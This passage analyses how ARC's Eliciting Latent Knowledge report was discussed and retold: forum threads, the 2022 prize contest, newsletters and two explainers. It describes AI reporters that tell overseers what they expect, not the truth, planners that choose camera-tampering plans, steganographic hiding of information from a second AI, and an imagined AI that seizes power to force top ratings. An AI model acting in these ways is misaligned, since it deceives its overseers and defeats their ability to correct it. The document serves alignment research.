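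Christiano replied that engineers could use ensembles, the separately trained reporters from the report's emergency plan. With the scores above, training one reporter under each penalty would produce two translators and one simulator. The simulator couldn't outvote the two translators, so they could still stop a theft despite the bad penalty.

This answers the question about harm, but the benefit depends on the reporters failing for different reasons. If each of five reporters had an independent 40% chance of being honest, at least one would be honest about 92% of the time. But the report's counterexamples don't look independent. The ones against complexity, computation time, downstream variables and consistency all involve a predictor that is very large compared with human thinking, and with such a predictor all four penalties might fail together. The rule also lets a single false alarm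 block a good plan. If ten independent reporters each raise a false alarm on 2% of safe plans, people would reject about 18% of them. An ensemble is therefore a sensible precaution for engineers who are short of time, but it doesn't solve the worst-case problem.

Another reader concluded that penalizing inconsistent answers would favor the wrong reporter. A reporter that fills in every variable in the human Bayes net can give answers that conflict under the net's own rules. Suppose people believe that when the video shows a diamond and the alarm is silent, the chance that the diamond has gone is one in a thousand. Given information about a theft, the direct translator might report that the video shows a diamond, the alarm is silent and the diamond has almost certainly gone. Each answer is right, but the combination contradicts what people believe about how likely these things are to occur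 together. According to the commenter, only the human simulator always avoids such conflicts, because it gets its answers by applying the human rules. The consistency checks in the report compare answers across different situations, which is partly why they are harder to dismiss.

### New proposals and a test on AlphaZero

A user called samsamoa found the argument compelling and wanted to know where people could try it out. The user proposed a version of the problem for AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself. Researchers had already begun to study AlphaZero's inner reasoning. Christiano replied by explaining what the proposed version would and would not test.

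The report's criteria suggest where such an experiment would be useful. Engineers could add a reporter that comments on chess positions, train it only on positions where strong players are sure of the answer, and then ask it about positions where those players would be confidently wrong. A human simulator would repeat the players' mistake, while a direct translator would report what the program had worked out. The experimenters could often check who was right by letting strong programs play the position out, whereas the owner of the SmartVault has no such check. The results would show whether the baseline strategy generalises to honest answers on its own, as some optimists expect.

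Chess lacks other parts of the problem. Every piece is in plain view, so there is no camera feed to fake, and the experiment would cover only Kumar's second difficulty, where people can see everything and still not understand it. Researchers would also learn about only one program, so success would be encouraging but would not meet the worst-case standard.

Other commenters took the builder's side and proposed new strategies.

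- One suggested an "Am I tricking you?" head. The model would propose an experiment, describe it, and estimate how much the result would be worth to it.
- Another wanted to replace the reporter with a "terrifier". It would look for the one extra sensor whose readings, with the plan unchanged, would be most likely to convince a human that something had gone wrong.
- John Maxwell answered with a separate post about eliciting latent knowledge through hypothetical sensors.

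The terrifier and the hypothetical sensors are attractive because a thief can't tamper with a camera that exists only in a question. But during training, engineers can check a forecast only against a real sensor, and a model trained on real sensors may learn to predict readings that include the effects of tampering. In its later post, the Alignment Research Center answered proposals from four researchers: Maxwell, Kumar, Davidad and Rohin Shah. The thread and the posts around it got at least these four to play the game rather than just read about it, as the center had hoped.

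### Ben Pace changes his mind

In January 2022 Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, explained why he had wanted to promote the post before a colleague did. He said Christiano's posts usually seemed like a single ingredient for a meal he couldn't identify. This report was one of the first times he felt he had been served the whole meal and could see how the earlier ingredients fit together. But in February he wrote that he was "much more confused" about what ELK means.

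The discussion may have made Pace notice questions he had missed on an easy first reading. By then Kumar had asked which of two difficulties the problem covered, and Steiner had asked whether its simplest question had an objective answer. One person's remark can't show that the discussion confused people. Still, Pace's praise in January was about seeing how the pieces fit, and a month later he was less sure which piece was central. Early enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence of how many readers could have stated the problem correctly.

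Another reader was puzzled by how ELK might fit into a full solution. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Cakey, an imaginary AI that people train by scoring its cakes from 1 to 10. Once it is clever enough, Cakey seizes power and forces everyone to give it a 10 for ever. Christiano and colleagues want to obtain Cakey's knowledge without training an AI that cares about cakes. They would search for instructions that let a person with AI assistance bake equally delicious cakes, then use ELK to make sense of any opaque instructions. The reader asked how people could use Cakey's model of the world if nobody had trained Cakey. The search is probably meant to find equivalent knowledge another way, but the question is understandable because two steps later the text gives the human judge access to "Cakey's great world model".

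### What reached the document

Commenters quoted the passages that puzzled or impressed them, so the thread preserves samples of the report's original text. Seven of these quotations can be compared with the document as it stood in May 2026, and all seven have the same wording. They include the sentence Ngo quoted about human Bayes nets, the paragraph Wei Dai quoted about advertisements, the argument that a large predictor defeats the complexity penalty, and the sentence about Cakey.

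One of the seven uses the word "necessary" where it should say "sufficient". It lists signs that a model knows something, then says that they aren't offered as "necessary" for knowledge, since a model might show every one of them and still not know. A commenter pointed out the mistake, but the word hasn't been changed.

| Question in the thread | What the document offered in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Why assume that people reason with a Bayes net? (Ngo) | The assumption, with no defence of it in the main text |
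| Does the approach depend on Bayes nets? (Ruby) | A passage explaining that the predictor's net is a simplified test case |
| Is "the same diamond" an objective fact? (Steiner) | The example of the chair, in an appendix |
| How should one read the passage on manipulation? (Wei Dai) | The wording he had misread |
| Why combine penalties that can backfire? (Karnofsky) | The plan to train many reporters and heed any that report tampering, in an appendix |
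| How can people use Cakey's knowledge if nobody trains it? | Both of the phrases that seem to conflict |

Someone who reads only the report, including its appendices, can find answers to Ruby, Steiner and Karnofsky. But they won't learn that Ngo's question was natural, that an experienced reader misunderstood the manipulation passage, or that the three authors gave Kumar slightly different answers.

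## How did people who had not read the report come to know the problem?

Most people who argued in the discussion thread had opened the report, even if some only skimmed it. Many others heard of ELK during 2022 through a contest with cash prizes, a blog, a newsletter, talks and courses. Most of these channels sent people to the report, and the explainers long enough to replace it came months later, so the evidence does not show that researchers learned the problem from these channels while few read the report.

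### A contest with the report as its rulebook

In the first week of January 2022, about three weeks after publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder, the role in the report that proposes training strategies, and offered prizes for good proposals. A proposal earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. It could earn $50,000 if ARC had not already considered it and either found it promising enough or needed a new idea to find a counterexample. Entrants could therefore win without solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

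ARC also paid four people for ideas they had proposed before the contest: $5,000 to David Dalrymple (known on the forums as "Davidad"), $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. It added the relevant counterexamples to its list, which made the contest a little harder for later entrants.

The Alignment Research Center said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem. Under the heading "Ask dumb questions!" it promised to do its best to answer every clarifying question, and people could email a rough outline to ask whether it was likely to qualify. They submitted entries as Google documents, and ARC asked for permission to comment on them. Some people may therefore have learned about ELK from ARC's comments on their own entries.

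Readers could not learn the problem from the announcement alone. It never mentions the diamond or the vault. ARC condensed its counterexamples into nine properties that a hard case might have, and warned that the list relied heavily on links to the report. For example, one property is that the predictor's Bayes net is very large but has a short description, simpler than the human's net. Someone who has read about reporters that memorise a simple predictor will see why that matters, but a newcomer probably won't.

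For people who had read the report, the announcement repeated that Bayes nets were only a test case. It also clarified that the "human's" Bayes net includes everything people could learn from AI assistants within a limited computing budget, so the human simulator imitates someone who has had a lot of help.

### What came in

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first judged the proposals that had arrived before 14 January. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes for eight of them. The awards add up to $70,000, but the list names only seven people. Jacob Hilton appears twice, once alone and once with Holly Mandel, which would explain the eighth winner. Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he could not accept a prize because he was on ARC's board.

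The contest closed on 15 February, and ARC announced the final results in early March. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each (Alignment Research Center, *ELK prize results*, 2022). The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

About five-sixths of the proposals arrived after the first cutoff, by which time several people had publicised the contest. The timing doesn't show that the publicity worked, because entrants also tend to wait for a deadline.

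Many entrants had the same ideas. Of the 29 prize-winning entries that the Alignment Research Center lists by type, 16 proposed training the reporter to give answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers ought to be more useful for this than a human simulator's. The breaker's reply is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent one. A dishonest reporter could pass information to the second AI through its phrasing, or through made-up answers to questions on which people have no firm view.

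ARC considered that reply too easy to count as a new counterexample, so it gave only an honourable mention to entries that the reply defeated. The prizewinning entries blocked the reply, for instance by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers and requiring those answers to be consistent with one another. To defeat these entries, ARC had to assume that a reporter could hide its message in a plausible story about details that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

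ARC had already considered most of the approaches in some form, and said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The entrants may have understood the game well enough to arrive at ARC's approaches themselves, or the report's examples may have steered them there. Either way, they had absorbed much of the report.

### One entry played through

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for proposing to compress the predictor's state, as did an entrant known only as "P". They started from the idea that the human simulator needs the video, but the direct translator can do without it if it has the facts the predictor has already worked out.

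The builder therefore puts a bottleneck between the predictor and the reporter:

1. A compressor takes the predictor's full state and produces a much smaller summary, *Z*.
2. The reporter sees only *Z* and has to answer a set of questions, *S*.
3. Another AI, the reconstructor, tries to recover the video from *Z*, and training penalises the compressor whenever it succeeds. A simpler version just makes *Z* as small as possible.

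Suppose *S* contains three yes-or-no questions: whether the diamond is in the room, whether the camera is showing the real room, and whether anybody else is there. The answers fit into three bits, while a video takes up millions. A reporter with only those three bits has no video from which to simulate a viewer's beliefs, and the builder hopes that the bits will hold the true answers.

The breaker replies that the simulation can happen before the bottleneck. The compressor still sees the predictor's whole state, including the video, so it can compute what a viewer would believe and encode that in *Z*. The three questions have eight possible combinations of answers. In the most compact code, a combination the viewer would give probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a probability of 1/8 takes three. After an undetectable theft, *Z* encodes "yes, yes,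 no", and the reporter outputs those answers without simulating anyone.

This dishonest scheme does very well in training. The reconstructor can't learn anything from *Z* beyond what the answers imply, and the answers repeat any mistakes the human labellers made. The Alignment Research Center considers the code substantially better than any that would help a direct translator, because it discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

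ARC was less sure that a real compressor could do this. The most direct method goes through every possible world to work out how likely a person would think each set of answers. Even the number of answer sets grows quickly, from about a million for 20 yes-or-no questions to about 10³⁰ for 100. Approximations that take little computation exist in some settings, but it is an additional pessimistic assumption that one is always available, which is why the idea earned a prize.

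The Alignment Research Center also conceded that the bottleneck seems to make a bad reporter's job harder. The center expected that, in practice, the best compressor would do something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. This is fairly encouraging for an engineer who wants a method that usually helps, even though the strategy officially failed.

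### What the contest taught

To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample on ARC's list, so the winners must have understood the problem well. Winning proposals made up about 16% of the total, or 28% with the honourable mentions. These figures are a minimum estimate of how many entrants understood the problem, since a person could understand the report perfectly and still have no new idea. ARC warned that failing to win a prize was little evidence of a proposal's value, and that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

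The winners included people who already knew the problem, such as Carl Shulman, whom the report thanks for comments, and Kumar and Maxwell, who already had retroactive prizes. ARC also listed Karnofsky's entries, although he could not be paid.

There is less evidence about the entrants who won nothing. One of them, commenting on the forum copy of Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, said they had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends but had picked up a few basics of modern machine learning. That is useful, but it is different from understanding ELK.

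In the same comments, Dalrymple estimated that he would have been only half as likely to think of his own idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and he asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of his $5,000. He based the split on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they might have joined. If Viteri joins second, he raises the chance of success from a half to one, so he adds half the value. If he joins first, he adds nothing on his own, so the average is a quarter. Viteri's comment helped Dalrymple think about how to solve the problem, but Dalrymple may well have learned what the problem was from the report.

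An earlier contest drew 99 entries over four rounds (40, 37, 12 and 10), according to LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. The ELK contest drew twice as many in about six weeks. It also offered far more money, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from interest in ELK rather than in the $50,000.

### Karnofsky's pitch to outsiders

On 5 January 2022 Karnofsky urged readers of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, to enter the contest. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, he wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. He argued that entering would also help people who recruit for alignment research, or who need an opinion on how hard alignment is, because they would see the work up close. He compared this to visiting a charity before recommending it, which is helpful but not decisive.

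Karnofsky thought ELK was a good place to start because the field was too young to have a large literature that newcomers had to read first. Players also had to make only a single move in the game, had several examples to work from, and could ask naive questions. He added that ARC feared good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

He expected most players to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, and called the report "extremely dense". He wrote that it had not been optimised or tested for clarity, and that many people would lack the background to follow it.

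He also said that one of his contributions to the draft was to ask why some very basic steps would not solve the problem. The authors had expected readers to see the flaws in those steps for themselves, and they changed the text to explain them.

Readers of Karnofsky's post would have learned something close to what the report argues only if they reached the appendix. At the start of the post, a single AI operates the vault, and people want to reward it for telling the truth about the robber instead of deceiving them. This version combines the report's predictor, planner and reporter into one AI and makes the problem sound like catching a liar. The appendix, which is mostly excerpts from the report, describes the three parts separately and explains that the questions are about the outside world rather than whether the AI is "lying".

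Karnofsky also wrote a summary for his blog, Cold Takes, and linked to it on the EA Forum on 6 January. *AI alignment research links* leaves out the report's vault example. It contrasts answering a question as a human judge would with answering it truthfully, which keeps the central difficulty but omits nearly everything the report does with it. Karnofsky told his readers that the summary was oversimplified. He also said that although the contest required no background in alignment, he expected most people who could follow it to have some technical background and basic familiarity with machine learning.

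Under the contest announcement, a reader who wanted to check their understanding posted another summary. It covers many rounds of the game in a few paragraphs each, but it describes the "predictor" as the AI in charge of protecting the diamond. It also presents imitative generalization as a plan to build a human simulator much smarter than a person and put it in charge of the vault. In the report, the technique is a search for beliefs that people could adopt, so anyone who relied on the comment would have learned a different proposal.

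### The newsletter summary that never came

The *Alignment Newsletter*, which Rohin Shah founded in 2018, was an obvious place to look for a summary. It summarized new research, usually with Shah's opinion, and had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's page on the newsletter. Shah knew the problem well, since ARC had already responded to an approach he had proposed.

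Issue 171 of the Alignment Newsletter, dated 21 January 2022, mentioned ELK only as a news item. Shah wrote that ARC had published a technical report and was offering prizes, and he recommended the contest as a way for people to test their fit for theoretical alignment research. He thought even someone without much background could get up to speed in tens of hours. He gave the deadline as the end of January, though ARC later accepted entries until 15 February. He said he would try to summarise ELK the following week, "but no promises".

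The next issue of the Alignment Newsletter, number 172, came out more than five months later. In it, Shah apologised for the gap and explained that he had been busy and a little tired of writing the newsletter. The issue lists jobs, prizes and other opportunities that were still open. Issue 173 followed on 21 July and is mainly about language models from DeepMind, where Shah worked. It is the latest issue Shah lists in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. No summary of the report has turned up in any of the three issues, so subscribers read about the contest but apparently never got an explanation of the problem from the newsletter.

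### A talk, a reading group and a recording

Christiano presented the problem in a speaker series at Harvard and MIT, which people could attend in person or online. His abstract opens with a model that predicts the next frame of a video by working out the positions and speeds of objects. He promised to explain a naive way of getting such a model to answer honestly, why he expected it to fail in powerful systems, and what ARC was trying instead. The organisers aimed the series at people interested in contributing to alignment research, some of whom had presumably not read the report. The EA Forum listing doesn't show how many people attended, because registration was on another site.

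At Oregon State University, Quintin Pope invited an AI reading group to a Friday meeting on ELK because one of its members had expressed interest. His email linked to the Google document and included its opening paragraphs. Pope did not offer a summary, though the group may not have finished the report before Friday.

People could also listen to the report. BlueDot Impact published a narration by Perrin Walker for its AI Safety Fundamentals course and linked the Google document as the source. Listeners hear the original wording, but a recording has to leave out or describe the drawings.

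Pope's email and the recording were both ways of getting more people through the report itself, so neither supports the idea that retellings displaced it. But they are only two examples, and nobody has published a count of how many courses or reading groups used the report and how many used an explainer.

### How many people did the channels reach?

The forum copy of the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement has a list of links with dates and scores for many of the posts that followed. The table also includes the scores of the report's announcement and a later post by Christiano.

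| Date | Post | What it offered a newcomer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2021 | Announcement of the report | A link to the report | 228 |
| 5 January 2022 | Karnofsky's pitch | A short retelling, with excerpts | 110 |
| 6 January 2022 | Karnofsky's research links | A few paragraphs for general readers | 16 |
| 21 January 2022 | *Alignment Newsletter* 171 | News of the contest | 32 |
| 9 March 2022 | Contest results | Proposals and their counterexamples | 139 |
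| 8 June 2022 | Marius Hobbhahn's summary | A condensed version of the report and the contest | 70 |
| 4 September 2022 | "How To Know What the AI Knows" | A beginner's explainer | 7 |
| 17 September 2022 | "A Bite Sized Introduction to ELK" | A beginner's explainer | 5 |
| 25 November 2022 | Christiano's "Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK" | ARC's later thinking | 138 |

The report's announcement has the highest score and the explainers for beginners have the lowest, which is weak evidence that the forums' readers didn't rely on explainers. It is weak because LessWrong and the EA Forum give more weight to votes from established users, so a score isn't a count of people. Established users are also the least likely to need a beginner's guide, and beginners who learn from a post may not have an account to vote with.

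The list is also a limited measure of reach because a link to the contest doesn't mean that the post explained ELK. Many of the list's roughly 30 separate posts have titles about careers, university groups, grants or projects to build up the field, and their writers were probably citing the contest as a way to find talented people.

Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* probably reached the widest audience of any explainer. He wrote it in July 2022 for the general readership of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and introduced ELK as a "technical report / contest / paradigm", which suggests that by then the name also referred to the contest. The contest had closed five months earlier, so readers could not have used his post to prepare an entry. Hobbhahn's summary also appeared too late for that.

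Akash and Vaniver both wrote retrospective reviews of the report on LessWrong. Akash guessed that 100 to 500 people had engaged with it, and said that ELK was discussed at retreats and gave people a shared vocabulary. Akash also noted complaints about the report's length and missing context, and an objection to worst-case reasoning.

The contest's first round had 1.2 proposals per entrant. At that rate, 197 proposals would have come from about 164 people, which is within Akash's guessed range. This isn't independent confirmation, because the contest's totals were public and Akash may have used them.

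Akash was describing the community around Berkeley, California, where ELK was unusually easy to encounter. In mid-2022, according to a job advertisement by Shah, ARC shared an office space called Constellation with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. People there could ask the report's authors about ELK in person. Akash's review is good evidence of how the vocabulary spread there, but not of whether or how a doctoral student in another country learned of the problem. Vaniver had posted an ELK submission in March 2022, so neither reviewer can tell us much about people who knew the problem only from a summary.

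EleutherAI's page for its empirical research project, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, credits Christiano and ARC with a report that "comprehensively explains the problem". One would expect this acknowledgement if researchers had used the report, but it doesn't prove that everyone on the project read it or that they first heard of ELK from it. Citation counts have the same weakness, because a researcher can cite the report after learning about the problem from a colleague or a blog.

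A survey that Shah advertised in July 2022, run in partnership with the Centre for Effective Altruism, could have provided better evidence. It asked people which resources had helped them learn about alignment or keep up with it, but no published results that mention ELK have turned up. Karnofsky had also asked people who tried the contest how long they spent and how far they got. A tally of those answers would show how many gave up while still trying to understand the report, since the contest's figures leave them out.

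## What did the best-known explainers leave out or change?

Two explainers from the summer of 2022 were long enough to be read in place of the report. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, published a forum summary in June, and Scott Alexander wrote about ELK on Astral Codex Ten in July. Hobbhahn kept the report's order, covering the baseline and all eight strategies in the main text, then added the ideas that had won prizes in the contest. He estimated that his summary was less than a fifth as long as the report. Alexander chose three strategies as a representative sample and spent much of his post on why the problem matters.

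The table compares both with the eight points that a faithful retelling has to keep.

| Point | Hobbhahn | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor and the planner are separate | Changed: the AI learns "to produce predicted observations that look good" | Changed: the vault is "a reward-getting machine" |
| Questions concern the outside world | Kept: "object-level observations about what happened in the room" | Kept for the vault: "is the diamond really safe?" |
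| The reporter is an extra head | Kept: "add a reporter part to the model" | Kept: "heads" on the same "body" |
| A counterexample is a possibility | Partly changed: "the reporter has learned to simulate the humans" | Mostly kept: the machine may "just flip a coin" |
| Bayes nets are only an example | Omitted: they "aren't strictly necessary" | Changed: ARC "really like modeling this as Bayes nets" |
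| Questions are narrow | Kept in a definition ("a concrete fact that a human can understand"), changed in an example | Omitted |
| A solution must be competitive | Kept: "one that doesn't require more compute" | Omitted |
| The problem may be soluble | Kept: ARC is "cautiously optimistic" | Kept: "maybe 1/3rd chance" |

Most of the omissions are normal for a short explainer, and Hobbhahn tells readers that he is skipping the Bayes nets. Alexander does more harm by not mentioning that a solution must use few resources. He explains that a superintelligent vault might use tricks that no human operator would think of. Many readers will then suggest that other AIs could teach the operator those tricks. The report's objection is about the resources this would take, so readers who don't know about that requirement can't see why anyone would reject the idea.

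Alexander also added an update newer than the report, quoting co-author Mark Xu, who wrote in April 2022 that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" without revealing any core obstruction. Xu put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. Christiano had put it at 50% in the report, but these are different people's guesses, so the lower figure doesn't show that ARC was losing hope.

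### One model where the report has two parts

In the report, engineers train the predictor only to forecast video accurately. Hobbhahn describes training a single model by having people judge its forecasts repeatedly until the forecasts look good. These two kinds of training would produce very different models, as three possible plans for the vault show.

| Plan | What the camera will show | Forecast from a model that aims at accuracy | Forecast from a model that aims at good ratings |
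|---|---|---|---|
| Trap the thief | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond |
| Let the thief go and put a photo over the lens | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond |
| Do nothing | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal | Diamond |

A model rated on how its forecasts look should forecast a safe diamond whatever the vault does, so it is useless for choosing between plans. Such a model also undermines the report's argument that there is knowledge to elicit, which is that the predictor could not get the second and third rows right without keeping track of the thief, the photo and the diamond.

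Hobbhahn probably did not mean his description so literally. Later, when discussing the penalty on computation time, he describes a "SmartVault predictor" whose work the reporter can reuse, which matches the report's setup. But readers who take his opening literally would conclude that the predictor learns to produce false pictures and that ELK is meant to catch it.

The report's wording makes this mistake easy. Christiano and colleagues use "SmartVault AI" for the whole system, then describe it as thinking up attacks. In one of their examples, the SmartVault both forecasts what the camera will show and swaps the diamond for a fake. They also hope to avoid a world where AI systems are "searching for plans to fool us", although their planner only searches for plans that look good, some of which happen to be deceptive. Hobbhahn's remark that the AI "is still trying to fool us" is close to their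 phrase.

Alexander also departs from the report in how the vault AI is trained. His AI plays millions of simulated games against thieves, acting at random at first. After each game, a person looks at the camera image and presses a reward lever if it shows the diamond or a punishment lever if it doesn't. If a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the lens and escapes, the AI still gets the reward, and training nudges it towards helping thieves do this again.

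This suggests that tampering has to succeed during training before it becomes dangerous. In the report, the planner could pick a tampering plan the first day it is used, even if nobody had ever rewarded one, because the forecast video looks fine. Alexander does warn that an AI might learn the wrong goal from perfect ratings, but he treats this as a matter of luck. The report's planner goes by appearances because the engineers built it that way, and luck plays no part in that, though the engineers don't know which reporter they will get.

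Alexander's simulations also allow a solution that the report's vault does not. Whoever programs a simulated theft can look up where the simulated diamond is and press the right lever without consulting the camera. Christiano and colleagues agree that engineers with true labels would be better off, but their vault guards a real diamond, and an undetectable theft leaves no record to look up.

Still, the change is less serious than it seems. A footnote in the report extends the problem "almost verbatim" to model-free agents, which learn from reward without a separate predictor. On the forum page *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, someone answering for ARC wrote that ARC hoped to train AI systems directly on how much people like the actions they propose. ELK would tell overseers what the system understands and they don't, before they judge its proposals. The respondent added that the same difficulty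 arises when engineers train a model to evaluate actions and then search against its evaluations, which is the case in the report.

Alexander's vault is quite close to the use ARC had in mind, though his raters judge a picture at the end of each game, while ARC's would judge proposed actions. The report's heading for the relevant passage includes "model-based RL" (reinforcement learning), which many readers will associate with rewards and punishments.

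Alexander is clearer than the report on one point. He warns readers not to think of the thief as outwitting the AI. The problem would remain even if the AI were clever enough to stop any thief in the world, because nobody trained it to care whether the diamond stays.

### From translation to honesty

Hobbhahn repeats the report's point that the questions are about the room and do not depend on ideas such as "lying". But he also writes that ELK aims for answers that reflect the model's beliefs as if it "had drunk a truth serum", which makes a problem of translation sound like one of reluctance. In stories, truth serum works on someone who knows the answer and speaks the questioner's language but would rather keep quiet. The predictor has the answer and isn't reluctant to give it, but it can't put anything into words until engineers train a reporter.

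Hobbhahn mentions the truth serum when he distinguishes ELK from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He says interpretability researchers often examine single neurons or small circuits, while a solution to ELK would let people get answers without understanding the model in detail. Christiano and colleagues call the two approaches "extremely closely related", because if one neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, engineers could read it. Readers who see only Hobbhahn's contrast might conclude that interpretability is no route to ELK. Christiano and colleagues think the main difference is in method, since interpretability researchers mostly study existing models while ARC looks for solutions that work even in the worst case, a difference Hobbhahn also notes.

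His comparison with political advisers works better. A leader who promotes people for agreeing with him ends up surrounded by yes-men, who have learned to predict what he believes instead of describing the world. Because the way he selects advisers causes this, it can happen even if he never hires anyone disloyal. Testing them on things he already knows won't help, because the yes-men and the honest advisers give the same answers on those subjects. The comparison explains the tie between the two reporters without any machine learning. Hobbhahn calls the analogy imperfect. One weakness is that a yes-man often knows the truth and hides it, while a human simulator doesn't consult the predictor's knowledge of the theft.

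Hobbhahn's reporter gives more information than the report requires. In his example, it says without being asked that one sensor is twisted and another is frozen, so the diamond is gone even though it appears to be there. In the report, raters need only a "no" to a question about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues also accept that the reporter may not mention important events if people lack the concepts to ask about them.

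Hobbhahn goes further with an imagined assistant that designs education policy. A good solution to ELK, he writes, would ensure that the assistant is honest and helpful, offers the best policy and explains the caveats unprompted. The report's version of ELK covers narrower questions than which policy is best. Officials could ask whether a given school would still be open next year and expect a truthful answer, but they would have to think of the question themselves and decide whether they liked the policy. Hobbhahn's readers could easily expect much more from a solution than the report promised.

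Alexander begins his Astral Codex Ten post with a superstition. If you ask a weak language model what happens when you break a mirror, it answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Alexander supposes that the advanced model would call this a superstition if asked directly. He argues that the model hasn't made a mistake, because it is trained to predict how a text continues, and texts about broken mirrors often continue with bad luck. The example is a good introduction to latent knowledge because the model can produce the true answer but gives a false one, and has no motive for hiding anything.

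But everyone involved knows the right answer about mirrors, so people can mark the model's replies right or wrong, and Alexander agrees that doing so would probably fix the superstitions. ELK is about cases where nobody can mark the replies. Alexander introduces such a case a few paragraphs later, when he supposes that the AI is smarter than its teacher and that the teacher has marked one answer wrongly. Readers who mainly remember the mirror example will think that ELK is about chatbots repeating popular errors.

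The report partly supports Alexander's opening. Christiano and colleagues worry that, as language models surpass people, it will become unclear whether the models are expressing their own beliefs or predicting what a human would say. In an appendix comparing ELK with earlier work, they also list "Truthful AI", a proposal for norms against AI systems that misrepresent reality, and describe ELK as an attempt to overcome simple obstacles to that proposal. Alexander's title makes this connection the main subject.

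He also makes labelling errors sound more decisive than the report does. In his mirror example, one wrongly marked answer is enough to rule out telling the truth, and he says that a vault AI whose raters are sometimes fooled will "definitely" learn to convince people that the diamond is safe. He quotes the report's sentence that "if the human ever makes a mistake" training would prefer the human simulator. That sentence supports him when read alone, but a footnote in the report allows for a few wrong labels.

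Alexander correctly explains that the reporter is an additional head, but his examples give each head a personality. He describes a chess program in which one head wants black to win and another wants white to win, then a strawberry-picking robot with a truth-telling head that can answer questions about the picker. When he returns to the diamond, he writes about a "reporter AI" that can reason as a human would "if it wants". The reporter starts to seem like a separate, honest AI watching a dishonest one.

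Replacing a question about the room with one about lying can affect an argument. In *ELK shaving*, a forum user takes a paragraph from page 7 of the report, in which raters ask whether the video shows what is really happening, and paraphrases it as asking whether the AI is telling the truth. The user then asks how trusting the reply differs from trusting the AI not to deceive you in general. The objection has some force under either wording, since the whole problem is whether to trust the reporter. But the paraphrase makes ELK seem circular, because it asks an AI suspected of lying to confirm its own honesty. In the report, the answer comes from an output with its own training, and most of the text is about when that training would fail. Immediately before the paraphrased sentence, the report says that the facts at issue do not include whether the AI is "lying".

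### What the Bayes nets were doing

Hobbhahn leaves out the Bayes nets, so his readers avoid the most common mistake in the discussion thread, which was mistaking a test case for ARC's method. Alexander includes the nets, but in a way that makes his readers likely to make that mistake. He presents them as something ARC likes, describes them as "little circles connected by lines", and admits that he doesn't know much about them. He never says that they represent only one of many ways a predictor might work.

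Hobbhahn's choice makes his explanation less clear when he comes to the human operator who tries to fool an observer. The report defeats this strategy with a reporter that checks for all hundred software flaws a person could think of. Hobbhahn says that this reporter simulates "the combination of the human observer and human operator". That gives the right result but doesn't explain how the reporter could simulate the operator, since it works only from the video and the actions and can't see which flaw the operator had in mind. The nets make this clear, because the reporter searches through everything the human concepts allow and so finds the operator's idea along with ninety-nine others. Alexander gets closer to this explanation when he says that the reporter can work out which tricks a smart operator would be likely to try.

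The missing nets also affect Hobbhahn's account of "downstream" variables. The report arranges variables in the order in which the predictor computes them, so the forecast video comes last. Hobbhahn arranges them chronologically and contrasts the theft with the last thing to happen. The two orders match if the predictor simulates the world forwards, minute by minute, as it does in the report's own example, but another predictor might compute the final picture early and fill in the events that lead to it afterwards. Later, when describing a contest entry, Hobbhahn reverses the term by saying that a reporter should rely "less on the observations and more on 'downstream' variables", although the predicted observations are the furthest downstream.

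### Penalties that backfire for the wrong reason

Alexander's account of the complexity penalty is the best passage in either explainer. He keeps the report's comparison between translating a few of the AI's terms and reproducing a whole human thought process, and says the penalty backfires once translating is the more complicated of the two. He also quotes the report's caveat that its physics example isn't very realistic.

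Hobbhahn writes that the penalty depends on the human's model being more complex than the AI's, and that it fails once the AI's model is very complex. But a much larger predictor doesn't necessarily need a much more complex translator. Suppose a single variable records whether the diamond is in the room. Picking out that variable among a billion takes about 30 bits of information, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion, and picking it out among a trillion takes about 40. The predictor can grow a thousandfold while the translator needs only about ten more bits.

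Now suppose the trillion-variable predictor has no single variable for the diamond, and the answer depends on a thousand variables scattered without any pattern. Listing them takes about 40,000 bits. If a human simulator takes 10,000 bits, the penalty now selects the simulator, whereas it selects the translator when the diamond has its own variable, even though the two predictors are equally large. These numbers are invented, but Christiano and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss interpretability. They say the hard cases are those where a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals.

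Engineers who relied on Hobbhahn's version might discard a complexity penalty as soon as their AI outgrew the human model, long before the penalty stopped working. The report makes this reading easy because the counterexample's heading, "the predictor's Bayes net may be very big", is about size.

Alexander makes a smaller mistake by replacing the report's example, counting the people in the room, with a reporter that looks up the diamond's atoms one by one. Looking up many atoms takes a long time, but the instructions for doing it can be short. The report calls the function that checks every position for the diamond "simple". People are a better example because the instructions for recognising them can't be so short.

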